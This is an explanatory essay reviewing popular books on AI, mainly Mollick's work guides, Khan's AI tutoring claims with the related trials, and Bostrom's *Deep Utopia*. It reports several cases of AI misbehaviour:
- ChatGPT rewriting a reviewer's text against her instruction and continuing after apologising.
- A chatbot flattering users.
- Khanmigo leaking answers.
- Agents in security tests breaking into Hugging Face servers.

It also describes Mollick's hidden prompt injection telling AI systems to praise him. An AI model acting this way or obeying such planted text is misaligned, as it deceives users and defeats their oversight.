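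Amodei's essay leaves out the dangers because he wanted to describe the world "if everything goes right". He writes that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and that world. He later wrote a companion essay about them, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the companion essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Socher's publisher, PublicAffairs, doesn't mention catastrophe in its description of *The Eureka Machine*, although the self-improving superintelligence in the book is what the pessimists fear most.

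Diamandis and Kotler include a chapter called "The Dark Side of Abundance". Yet in their opening chapter they compare modern technology to the miracles of the Old Testament, and their examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Kirkus Reviews found them too relaxed about the collection of personal data. These tools get cheaper as technology improves, so abundance will also help governments that want to watch their citizens.

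Kass lists misaligned superintelligence first among the risks of AI, but he told McKinsey that people have "proven that we're pretty good at alignment" and that the difficulty lies in agreeing on whose values to use. "Proven" is too strong when models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. He worries most about individuals and small groups who might use AI to steal or to make biological weapons, and he estimates that about 9% of people are ill-intentioned or antisocial. This danger comes directly from the promised abundance, because an AI that makes expert knowledge of biology easy to obtain makes it easy for these people to obtain too. The slow laboratory work that delays cures may also delay biological weapons, so automating it would remove some protection.

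Both books also trace fear of AI to the way the brain works. Diamandis and Kotler say that people imagine the apocalypse when the world changes faster than they can understand. Kass blames a bias that made our ancestors treat every rustle in the grass as a predator. Such biases are real, and they may well make people too gloomy about poverty or literacy, where good figures can correct them. But Kass himself says that assuming the worst was far safer when the stakes were life or death. Our ancestors wasted a little energy if they ran from the wind, but they could die if they ignored a predator. People who fear extinction from AI think that we are in the same position.

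## What do the guides to working with AI say about its dangers?

Ethan Mollick promises much less than Kurzweil or Diamandis. *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024), his guide to using AI at work and in class, deals mostly with ordinary dangers, such as a report that cites an invented source or a trainee who never properly learns the job. He also gives a chapter to the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity, but advises readers to worry more about other things. His second book on AI, *Co-Existence* (October 2026), covers AI that works alone for hours, which makes his main safety rule much harder to follow.

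### Four rules and a jagged frontier

Mollick's advice in *Co-Intelligence* comes down to four rules:

1. Always invite AI to the table. Try it on everything you do, because nobody can tell you in advance where it will help.
2. Be the human in the loop. Check what the AI produces and keep the judgement to yourself.
3. Treat AI like a person, and give it a particular character. You might ask it to act as a sceptical editor, for instance.
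4. Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use. It may manage next year what it can't do today.

The first rule follows from what Mollick calls the jagged frontier. On the website for *Co-Existence*, he asks readers to imagine a map on which tasks lie further from the centre the harder they are for people. The wall around the tasks that AI does well zigzags, so AI can do one task well and do badly at another that people find no harder. It can draft a legal brief as well as an expensive attorney, yet it has trouble staying consistent through a long conversation. We therefore can't tell from a task's difficulty for people whether to trust AI with it, and have to find out by trying.

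The third rule is the most disputed. In *Book review*, written for a Canadian journal, the retired university librarian Ridley (2024) found the rules mostly wise but objected that machines "are nothing like people". Mollick would partly agree. *AI & Relationships*, an educator's discussion of the book, quotes him as saying that AI is not human but often behaves as we would expect a human to. The rule is useful for getting better answers, but someone who tells a chatbot to be a doctor may start to trust it like one. Mollick himself says people tend to credit chatbots with more intelligence than they have.

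The book describes several roles for AI, including coworker, tutor and coach, and the chapter on coaching contains one of Mollick's best warnings. After formal education, people learn a profession by doing dull work for experts, who correct them. If the experts give that work to AI, the beginners lose their training. In *Living and working with AI*, his published notes on the book, Wink reports that Mollick considers this a bigger danger to education than the end of homework. Beginners have already lost training in surgery, where robots have disrupted apprenticeships and some trainees teach themselves from YouTube videos.

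Sakar and Nayak (2026), in *Co-Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Human Work and Learning*, considered this conflict between efficiency and learning one of the most fruitful ideas in Mollick's book. They found much less about who owns the data and the concentration of power in a few companies, which Mollick acknowledges but does not analyse at length.

### One apocalypse or many small catastrophes?

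Mollick's chapter "Aligning the Alien" opens with a thought experiment about how an AI with the harmless goal of making paper clips could cause a disaster. He accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could cause extinction, and gives odds of 2% to 12% that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Among nearer problems, he says that AI reproduces and magnifies stereotypes, for example by depicting judges as men 97% of the time. Developers use people's ratings to make models less harmful, but this also gives the models a Western outlook. He expects defence organisations to run models with no safeguards.

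He concludes that people should worry less about one giant apocalypse than about "many small catastrophes". The book describes several possible ones besides the lost apprenticeships. One is that managers will press a button to produce performance reviews and letters of recommendation, which matter largely because somebody spent time writing them.

Mollick moves on from the risk of extinction on the grounds that it is very uncertain and that dwelling on it makes people feel powerless, according to *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick*. The review was published on LessWrong, a forum where many people take that risk seriously. The reviewer thought the book useful for beginners and didn't mind that it focused on other topics, but found these reasons unconvincing. An author can write about wildfires without covering climate change, the reviewer argued, but it would be odd to call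 climate change too disempowering to discuss. The reviewer also pointed out that Mollick urges readers to get involved in smaller AI issues before others decide for them, and that much the same companies are responsible for both kinds of problem.

The odds Mollick cites also make uncertainty a poor reason to focus on the short term. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 2% chance of losing that many means an expected toll of 16 million deaths, and a 12% chance means 96 million. Only a great many small catastrophes would match that. These odds are only guesses, though, and most readers can do far more for a trainee in their own office than for the alignment of a superintelligence. Rose (2024), in *Learning to Live With AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* review that opens with the 12% figure, called Mollick's short-term focus "not-unreasonable". It is reasonable for a guide to office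 work, but Mollick is making a claim about what people in general should worry about, and he needs a better argument for it than the difficulty of estimating the largest danger.

Gebru and her co-authors also thought talk of extinction was a distraction, but they wanted laws to hold companies accountable. Mollick thinks regulation won't be enough and hopes for a broad response from society, with shared norms and informed citizens. He writes that "we" will decide what AI does, and Ridley objects that Mollick hardly discusses who "we" are.

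At the end of the book, Mollick sets out four possible futures. AI may stop improving, improve slowly, keep improving exponentially, or become a superintelligence, which he calls the "machine God". He thinks the second and third are most likely, and describes both as worlds where AI is everywhere but "very much in human control". Ridley found the scenarios "very shallow and unhelpful". Their main weakness is that the third future leads to the fourth unless something stops the growth, because an ability that keeps doubling will eventually pass any fixed level, including the human one. It also isn't obvious that people would stay in control as the doubling went on.

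### The consultants and the soap makers

Mollick took the term "jagged frontier" from an experiment he ran in 2023 with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The resulting paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026. D3 (2026), a research institute at Harvard Business School, notes that there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how AI affected professionals' work when the team began.

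According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the paper (2026), the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. In one set of 18 tasks, the consultants invented a product and planned how to sell it. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Weaker performers gained most. The gap between low and high performers shrank from 22% to 4%, according to Wink's notes.

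The researchers had designed another task that GPT-4 would fail. Consultants had to solve a business problem by combining figures from a spreadsheet with what people said in interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the correct answer, compared with 60% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. On average, using GPT-4 more than doubled the share of consultants who got it wrong, to about 35%, and the introduction to prompts didn't prevent this.

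These figures are out of date, because GPT-4 is far behind current models and the frontier has moved. The experiment is still good evidence that an AI's mistakes can make skilled people do worse than they would alone. The consultants were working in their own field, and most would have solved the problem without AI.

Most office work involves other people, so Mollick and several colleagues next studied teams. In the summer of 2024 they ran a trial with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, their 2025 working paper, describes how they randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, on real product development problems. According to Mi3, an Australian trade publication, participants came from research and commercial departments and worked on tasks for the company's business units, such as baby care and grooming.

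One person with AI matched the performance of a two-person team without it. Orrell reports in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* that AI raised the quality of individuals' solutions by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 64th percentile. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the version the researchers later published in a journal, covers 791 participants and has the same main result.

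For a company, this is a reason to use AI and perhaps also to employ fewer people. The second member of a team contributes ideas but also notices the first one's mistakes. If a company replaces that colleague with a chatbot, the remaining person must check both their own work and the AI's alone.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Mollick's second rule, to be the human in the loop, is supposed to deal with errors like the consultants'. He writes that people must be able to check the AI for "hallucinations and lies" and work with it without being taken in. (A hallucination is a plausible statement the model has made up.) The book also contains evidence that people find this hard. Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who used AI to assess job applicants, and found that some became lazier and missed good candidates. Those with the better AI were more careless because they had less reason to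 doubt it.

As a result, a better AI can sometimes lead to worse work. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of its answers, and an alert person catches 90% of the mistakes. Errors then remain in 1% of the answers. Suppose a better AI is wrong only 2% of the time, but the person has relaxed and catches just 20% of its mistakes. Errors then remain in 1.6% of the answers. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5% and the person still catches only 20% of the mistakes, errors remain in 0.4%. The AI's progress may therefore solve the problem for routine work, but it is less reassuring for work in which a single mistake could be disastrous.

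In *Book Review*, Armstrong (2025) describes using ChatGPT to edit her review of *Co-Intelligence* for a military journal. She teaches at the Baltic Defence College and describes herself as cautious about AI. She asked ChatGPT to reorganise her draft and point out repetition without changing her wording. It changed words and some of the content anyway, and she didn't notice until the fifth or sixth version. When she complained, it apologised and kept doing it. She tried to restore her original text but could no longer be sure which parts were hers. Armstrong was more suspicious of AI than most users and had just read a book that told her to check its work, but she missed the changes because she hadn't asked for any and so wasn't looking for them.

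She blames herself for this, but she has a wider criticism too. Mollick encourages people to experiment and learn from mistakes, which she thinks is fine in a classroom but unsuitable for armies, where mistakes can kill. She also thinks his emphasis on adapting to AI may put the burden on individuals and organisations when it should fall on developers and regulators.

Mollick's rule also assumes that people have the time and authority to follow it. He compares some users of AI to centaurs, half human and half horse, because they divide work clearly between themselves and the machine. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, explains that the writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" to mean a person drafted in to assist the machine. Doctorow thinks some workers love AI because they chose how to use it, while others find it worse than useless because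 it was imposed on them. An employee who must approve an AI's output every 30 seconds is formally a human in the loop, but has no real chance to think about that output.

### From four minutes to 17 hours

When Mollick wrote *Co-Intelligence*, people could check a chatbot's work because they took turns with it and saw every step. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have changed this. In November 2025, Mollick wrote that the human in the loop was changing from someone who fixes AI's mistakes to someone who directs its work (quoted in Willison, 2025).

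The best-known measure of the change comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published on the same day as *Co-Existence*, Mollick (2026) gives a figure of four minutes for early 2024, when GPT-4 was still the leading model. By April 2026, when he handed in the book, the figure was 17 hours, an increase of about eight doublings.

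METR then announced that its methods could no longer measure the best models accurately. Mollick mentions other studies suggesting that AI may now be able to do 17 weeks of work or more. In *The twilight of the chatbots* (2026), he describes a test in which the model Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and, for $251, built a software package that would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks.

A success rate of 50% is low for most purposes. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate are shorter, but their length grows in the same way. Checking matters a great deal at 50%, because someone who gives an AI ten tasks at the limit of its ability will get about five failures back and have to work out which ones they are.

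*Co-Intelligence* describes two ways of working with AI. *Co-Existence* adds a third, working as a conjurer, who summons agents, gives them a task and judges the result. In *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*, Arnold (2026) sorts her own work at a university into the three types.

| Way of working | What the person does | An example from Arnold's work |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Does one part, gives AI another and checks it | She reads and interprets interview data, and AI may suggest categories |
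| Cyborg | Works with AI throughout, so that their contributions blend | She develops a research argument in conversation with AI |
| Conjurer | Hands over a whole task and evaluates what comes back | An agent tracks students' admissions and flags missing information |

Arnold thinks *Co-Existence* is brilliant, but she wouldn't let AI do the first reading of interview data, because she has to understand the material herself. She used the AI service Perplexity to help write her article, but it sometimes confused Mollick's terms, and she had to make a good number of corrections.

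Mollick calls conjuring the most powerful way to use AI and says it carries new risks "as we lose control" over what the AI does to get its results. He made the charts for his anniversary post this way, giving Claude a few sentences of guidance. Within minutes it had done research and design that would have taken him hours. It also corrected his count of 28 months between the two books. Some of his feedback was "make it better". A person can say that after a few seconds with a chart, but checking its figures takes much longer.

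Mollick describes the problem more fully in a passage quoted by the sociologist Mark Carrigan. An AI made a map for Mollick, taking hundreds of small decisions that he didn't understand and had no chance to weigh in on. In *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, Carrigan (2026) sees Mollick gradually losing his faith as each generation of models leaves people less to do. Carrigan's reading goes too far, because Mollick also called the result miraculous in many ways. But Mollick's account is awkward for Hoffman's view that access to AI increases people's agency, because it shows users producing more than before with less say in how it turns out.

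By loss of control, safety researchers usually mean something worse, an AI that people cannot correct or stop, whereas Mollick could have thrown his map away. But the two problems are connected, because someone who can't follow an AI's decisions will have trouble noticing when it starts to pursue the wrong goal, and won't know who else has influenced it. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick admits that he hid text on the website for *Co-Intelligence* instructing AI systems to say that AIs everywhere respected his work. For a while, they often did. He says such tricks no longer work and now feel "somewhat exploitative", but a person who sends an agent to do research relies on it to resist more hostile attempts.

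Knowing the subject is the best protection for someone using AI. Mollick cites a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which people got better results in fields where they had more experience, while software engineers had no general advantage over other professions. This makes his warning about apprenticeships more urgent, because companies will need experts to judge what agents produce, but agents are taking over the work that used to turn beginners into experts.

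### When should an agent ask a person?

At some companies, people no longer check AI's work. In *Agency and Agents* (2026), Mollick describes a software company whose rules forbid people to write or review code. He thinks this can make sense for routine software, which engineers can test automatically, but not for most organisations. With Lilach Mollick, his wife and research partner, he proposes a "Twilight Factory", in which agents do most of the work but ask people for help. A separate agent would decide when to involve somebody.

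The guides describe at least four situations in which an AI agent should turn to people. It should get approval before it spends money, contacts outsiders or looks at sensitive material. It should consult human experts who know more than it does. It should ask people for ideas, because research by Mollick and others found that AI's business ideas were more commercially viable than those of groups of people but very similar to one another. It should also hand over decisions that people would find interesting, so that they enjoy their work and develop the judgement they will need later.

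This is a more realistic plan than asking people to check everything. Approval is the easiest part to enforce, since an agent without access to the company's bank account can't spend its money. Mollick learned this when an agent emailed one of his colleagues, using a permission he had given earlier and forgotten to withdraw. Asking an expert is harder, because the agent has to recognise that it needs one. In *Co-Existence*, Mollick lists knowing when to say "I don't know" among the things AI still does badly. If agents ask too often, people also start approving requests out of habit, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters relied on their AI. One reader replied to the post that managers have no reason to preserve the interesting decisions if automation is more efficient.

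Mollick wrote the post after learning how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated during security tests in July 2026 to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He says such incidents prove that the control risks of AI are "not hypothetical", a clear change from 2024, when he treated the gravest dangers as too uncertain to dwell on. He then sets the control risks aside to discuss how organisations should use agents.

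The Twilight Factory would help with a careless agent like the one that emailed his colleague, but much less with a misaligned one, which would have no reason to ask for approval if it expected a refusal. To stop such an agent, somebody has to restrict what it can access and watch what it does, whether or not it asks for approval. An office manager can withdraw a permission, but has to rely on the developer, and any outside testers it allows, to look for misalignment before a model is released.

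## Have AI tutors done what the books promised?

Mollick fears that AI will take over the dull work beginners learn from, whereas Salman Khan expects AI to teach them. In *Brave New Words* (May 2024), Khan promises every child a patient tutor at a price schools can afford. His example is Khanmigo, the chatbot that his non-profit, Khan Academy, launched in March 2023 after OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4. ChatGPT solves an equation when a student asks it to, but Khanmigo is supposed to refuse and ask what the student thinks the first step should be.

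Schools already test students, so researchers can check this promise much sooner than Kurzweil's or Amodei's. Several teams have done so, and Khan himself has lowered his expectations.

### Bloom's two standard deviations

Khan's idea grew out of his own tutoring. Around 2002, when he was a hedge-fund analyst, he began helping his young cousin Nadia with maths by phone and instant message. Within a year he was teaching nearly a dozen cousins. He wrote practice software for them and later recorded video lessons, which became Khan Academy. *Review of Brave new words* (Garlikov, 2026) quotes a passage in which Khan says he wants a tutor of the kind "Aristotle was to Alexander the Great". It would track what each student understands and what motivates them, and share this with teachers and parents.

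Khan's main evidence that tutoring works so well is a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who wrote that students with a good tutor did two standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and typically about two-thirds of students score within one standard deviation of the average. Khan says a gain of two would lift a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 96th. On a normal curve it would be nearly the 98th, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 30 to the top.

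Later researchers found much smaller effects. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of tutoring in randomised trials at about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move the middle student in that class up to about twelfth. Bloom had relied mainly on experiments by two of his doctoral students, which lasted about three weeks and tested only material that had just been taught. Tutored students also took extra quizzes and had to correct their mistakes before moving on, so the tutor wasn't the only difference. Later trials often ran for months and used standardised tests, on which a few weeks of extra knowledge about one topic makes little difference.

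An effect of 0.3 is still among the largest that any change in schooling produces. But intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student each year, and school districts struggle to find tutors. An AI that did as well as an ordinary human tutor would therefore be a great success, though its effect would fall far short of Bloom's figure.

### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known warning about chatbots in schools is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. Some students used a GPT-4 tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a GPT-4 tutor with instructions meant to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and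 students with the guided version scored 127% higher.

The researchers then took the AI away and gave everyone an exam. Students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, the equivalent of getting about 50 marks instead of 60. The guided version largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better than the students without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

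This supports Khan's decision to make Khanmigo withhold answers. It also shows that success with AI help is a poor measure of learning, because the students with the guided tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did not do measurably better on the exam.

A trial at Harvard in the autumn of 2023 gave a much better result. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues taught 194 students two physics lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow. Half the students learned the first topic in class and half from an AI tutor, and they swapped for the second. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that students learned about twice as much from the AI. Their average score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The class was a demanding comparison, since students worked through problems together and the teachers had refined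 the course for years.

KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that Kestin gave the tutor all the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. The sessions were held at set hours and supervised over Zoom, and students took the test straight afterwards. Kestin doesn't want to replace classes. He thinks AI is good at introducing new material but poor at anything that requires knowing a lot about the student, which is what Khan most wants from a tutor.

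In Benin City, Nigeria, researchers invited first-year secondary students from nine public schools to use GPT-4 for English in a six-week after-school programme. About half of those eligible were interested, and the researchers chose participants from that group at random. The programme raised English scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, not far below the average gain from human tutoring. Teachers were in the room throughout, and the comparison group had no after-school lessons, so part of the gain may come from the extra hours of English.

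AI can also help the tutor instead of the student. In the trial described in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), which covered about 1,800 students, a model suggested to human tutors what they might say next. Students whose tutors received suggestions were four percentage points more likely than the others to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was nine points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* puts the cost at $20 per tutor a year. Despite the gains on individual lessons, it roughly estimates that a full year of such tutoring would raise scores on a standard test by only 0.024 standard deviations, or about one percentile for an average student.

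### Khanmigo in Tennessee

None of these trials tested what most schools would buy, which is a tutor that ordinary students can use for months during normal lessons. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low tested one such tutor, Khanmigo, from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades carried on as before, which in 14 of the schools included using other maths software.

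The program raised maths scores by 0.06 standard deviations per school year over the whole trial and by about 0.08 in the second year. It cost about $15 per student per year. Human tutoring at $3,000 would cost 200 times as much for perhaps three to five times the effect, so Khan was right that software can be very cheap for what it achieves.

But the AI seems to have contributed little. In earlier classrooms without Khanmigo, an hour of Khan Academy practice added 0.0047 standard deviations to scores on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it best. Students in the trial averaged 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone should have raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, enough to account for the whole effect that Oreopoulos and Low measured. The trial can't rule out some help from Khanmigo, because the comparison grades had neither the exercises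 nor the tutor.

Khanmigo may have helped so little because students didn't use it much and seldom discussed the mathematics when they did. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, which may just be how students respond to a tutor that keeps asking them. In others, students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer.

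Stanford researchers also had trouble getting children to use an AI reading tutor. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes their trial in two high-poverty school districts, where young children were supposed to do two half-hour sessions a week. Children working alone averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in the other. Having a person there to encourage them added one to four minutes. The children who did log on were more likely to be doing well already. The lead researcher, Carly Robinson, said the results don't show that AI tutoring fails, because the children never used it enough to find out.

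### Why the results differ

In the trials with good results, someone made sure that students or their tutors used the AI. The table also includes Rori, a maths tutor that students in Ghana used over WhatsApp.

| Trial | Who used the AI, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Nearly 1,000 high-school students, in practice sessions | Exam scores 17% lower with ordinary chatbot, no clear change with guided one |
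| Harvard | 194 students, in supervised sessions | About twice the learning on an immediate test |
| Nigeria | Secondary students from nine schools, with teachers present | About 0.23 standard deviations in English |
| Rori, Ghana | Students in 11 schools, in two school sessions a week | About 0.36 standard deviations in maths |
| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutors, in a trial with about 1,800 students | 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic |
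| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Students in 18 schools, with practice required but the tutor optional | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, mostly from practice |
| Stanford | Young children in two districts, who mostly didn't log on | Effect on reading unknown |

Besides use, the studies differ in their tests and comparison groups. The Harvard students took a test within minutes of their lesson, whereas the Tennessee students took one that covered a whole term or more. The students who used Rori and those in Nigeria also had fewer alternatives than children in Tennessee, many of whom would have used other software anyway.

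Another trial in Hamilton County came closer to isolating the effect of the AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school students the same kind of practice software, but only some got AI help. After a mistake, students with AI were more likely to get their next attempt right, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The most encouraging result a week later was a marginally significant gain on practised material among students who had AI help and also had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. AI help after mistakes probably teaches something, but the lasting benefit looks small.

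Supervision can make even older software much more effective. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal blame many ed-tech failures on practical obstacles in schools, such as technical problems and crowded timetables. In their trial in India, supervised use of Khan Academy at school raised scores by about 0.45 standard deviations, several times the effect in Tennessee.

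### "A non-event"

Khan had reached a similar conclusion before the Tennessee results came out. In an interview with Matt Barnum published by the education news site Chalkbeat on 9 April 2026, he said of Khanmigo, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* has the full story. In a TED talk three years earlier, Khan had predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen".

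He explained the disappointment by imagining that he walked into a classroom, sat at the back and waited for students to ask for help. Some would, but most wouldn't. Waiting for questions doesn't make students want to learn, and those with large gaps in their knowledge may not know what to ask. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that students "aren't great at asking questions well". Kristen Musall, who teaches geometry at an Indiana high school that was one of the first to adopt Khanmigo, found that it frustrated her students because it made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. She has stopped using it, though her superintendent still finds it useful.

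Khan now calls AI "part of the solution" and thinks the biggest gains will come from investing in "the human systems". In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Dan Meyer, a former maths teacher who writes about educational technology, took this to mean that the idea of software that tutors as well as people had died, crushed by Khan's own expectations.

Khan disagreed in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, saying he had claimed only that the first version changed learning less than many had hoped, not that AI tutoring had failed. He blames the tutor's placement beside the exercises, where students had to realise they needed help and then ask for it. Khan Academy has since built it into the exercises. According to *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026), the tutor now appears automatically after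 a wrong answer, and Khan plans to count problems that students redo with its help towards finishing an exercise.

These changes are sensible, but an early sign is discouraging. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The newer version goes further, but there are no results yet from a randomised trial of it. Khan Academy has also tested smaller improvements on its own users. For instance, telling Khanmigo how a student had done on recent problems made students 3.4% more likely to get the next problem right without help. Success without help is a better measure than a score achieved with AI, but it was measured only moments after the tutoring.

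Khan also overstates what the Tennessee trial showed. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers a third figure, 0.14 standard deviations, and says the researchers got it by looking only at students who stayed in the remedial program throughout the second year. The researchers deliberately avoided that approach because the students who improved most tended to leave. Instead, they divided the effect on everyone by the share of time students had spent in the program. This overstates the effect if students who left kept some of what they had learned. The 0.14 figure is also the combined effect of the exercises and the tutor, so we can't tell from it whether Khanmigo worked.

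Khan told Barshay that he doesn't regret releasing Khanmigo before he knew whether it was effective, because it did "no harm" and taught his organisation a great deal. This is the iterative deployment that Hoffman recommends, and the Tennessee results give no reason to think that it hurt anyone's maths. But Khan Academy learned slowly, taking about three years to rebuild a tutor that students mostly ignored. OpenAI found out within days that its chatbot was flattering users, because they complained. Students who ignore a program have little reason to complain, and school districts are the customers who pay for it.

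### What the critics got right

John Warner, who taught writing for more than 20 years, had predicted the problem. In *AI Tutors*, a debate with Bailey about Khan's book in *Education Next*, he puts Khanmigo in a line of teaching machines that goes back to the 1920s. He argues that they all depend on getting students to use them. He cites Laurence Holt's "5 percent problem", the finding that only about one student in 20 uses online maths programs as recommended. He also points out that Khan had no evidence about engagement, because Khan had to finish the book within months of Khanmigo's launch.

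John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends Khan in the same debate. He thinks AI differs from earlier classroom technology because it gives people access to expertise as well as information. He expected tutors that could see, listen, remember a student's earlier work and respond to frustration. He also cites several of the trials above, although he appears to count the Harvard one twice. The trials show that AI can teach, but they provide little evidence about whether students will choose to learn from it.

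Warner was right about motivation but much less convincing about the models' ability. He wrote that language models are incapable of judgement and called them automatic syntax-generating machines. That view is hard to maintain, at least in mathematics, now that models prove famous theorems, and Khan says they are far better at maths than they were in 2022. Warner's worry about writing applies however capable the models are. Students learn to write by slowly working out what they mean, and a tutor that helps them finish faster may take away the part that teaches them.

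Garlikov, a philosophy teacher, is friendlier. In a review published six days after Khan's interview, he accepts the book's main claim that AI, if sufficiently perfected, could give every child with internet access an excellent tutor. He disagrees with Khan about what counts as a Socratic question and what motivates students. Both issues seem central, judging by the Tennessee messages, in which Khanmigo asked students many questions they didn't want to answer.

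### Cheating, data and control

*Brave New Words* focuses on dangers that concern schools: cheating, bias, false information, and threats to privacy and jobs. One of Khan's answers to cheating is to have students write during class, where the teacher can see them, and study the lesson at home. Garlikov objects that this doesn't help with online courses. In a Pew survey from late 2025, most American teenagers said cheating with AI was at least somewhat common at their school.

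Khan often responds to concerns about AI by saying that the danger is older than the technology. He writes that the risks to students' data "are the same ones we faced before", and he compares a chatbot that writes essays with parents and paid helpers who do the same. He is right that students cheated before chatbots, but few families could pay for an essay every week, and nearly every student can now get one free. Garlikov, who mostly agrees with Khan here, accepts that this difference in scale matters.

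Bailey raises the risk that students may grow attached to an AI tutor and come to rely on it. OpenAI has warned that people may do this with a chatbot that has a human-sounding voice. Khan wants students to trust their AI tutor and form a relationship with it, so this risk matters more as his tutor works better.

Loss of control over a misaligned AI isn't really part of the book's argument, and neither Bailey nor Warner brings it up. A guide for schools can reasonably leave it out, but Khan's usual reply wouldn't work for this risk, because no school has ever dealt with an AI more intelligent than its staff. Khanmigo is a small example of how hard it is to make AI follow even a simple rule. Its developers built it to withhold answers, but it sometimes gave them away. In tests between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy found a change that halved how often this happened.

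## What would people live for if AI did everything better?

In *Deep Utopia* (March 2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if AI did every task better than they can and could write new knowledge straight into their brains. In such a world, nobody would need to know anything, including the things Khan wants AI to teach children.

### A question that starts after the danger

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. *Deep Utopia* assumes that people have avoided this, governed superintelligence well and made good use of the wealth it creates. On the Clearer Thinking podcast (*The path to utopia*, 2024), Bostrom said the book sets aside three problems: making AI systems do what we want, stopping people from using them to fight and oppress one another,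 and treating digital minds properly if they turn out to matter morally. He thinks we should spend most of our time on getting to a good future, but that somebody should ask what comes next.

Bostrom's question therefore doesn't depend on how likely his three assumptions are. If someone gives each an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. At 20% each, it is under 1%. A reader could accept everything in *Deep Utopia* and believe either figure. Bostrom also hasn't withdrawn his earlier warnings. When the podcast's host asked him whether recent progress in AI had changed his mind about *Superintelligence*, he said the book had "held up really well".

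In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, the journalist Steven Levy argued to Bostrom that the United States is already very rich and still denies services to its poor, so even if AI could provide abundance for everyone, Americans wouldn't share it. Bostrom replied, "You might be right." He explained that his book assumes reasonably good government, under which everyone would get a share.

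He asks the question now partly because he thinks our civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants. He hopes that whoever makes the choice, perhaps in an AI lab or a government, will have read something like his book first. His other reason is to find out which of our values we hold for their own sake, by imagining them under the extreme conditions of a utopia. He compares this to a particle accelerator, where physicists smash particles together to find out what they are made of.

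The book is written as a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom. Students interrupt him, and he assigns them strange stories, including one about a space heater that inherits a fortune. This format lets the real Bostrom try out an idea, have a student object to it, and leave the question open.

### From losing a job to losing a reason

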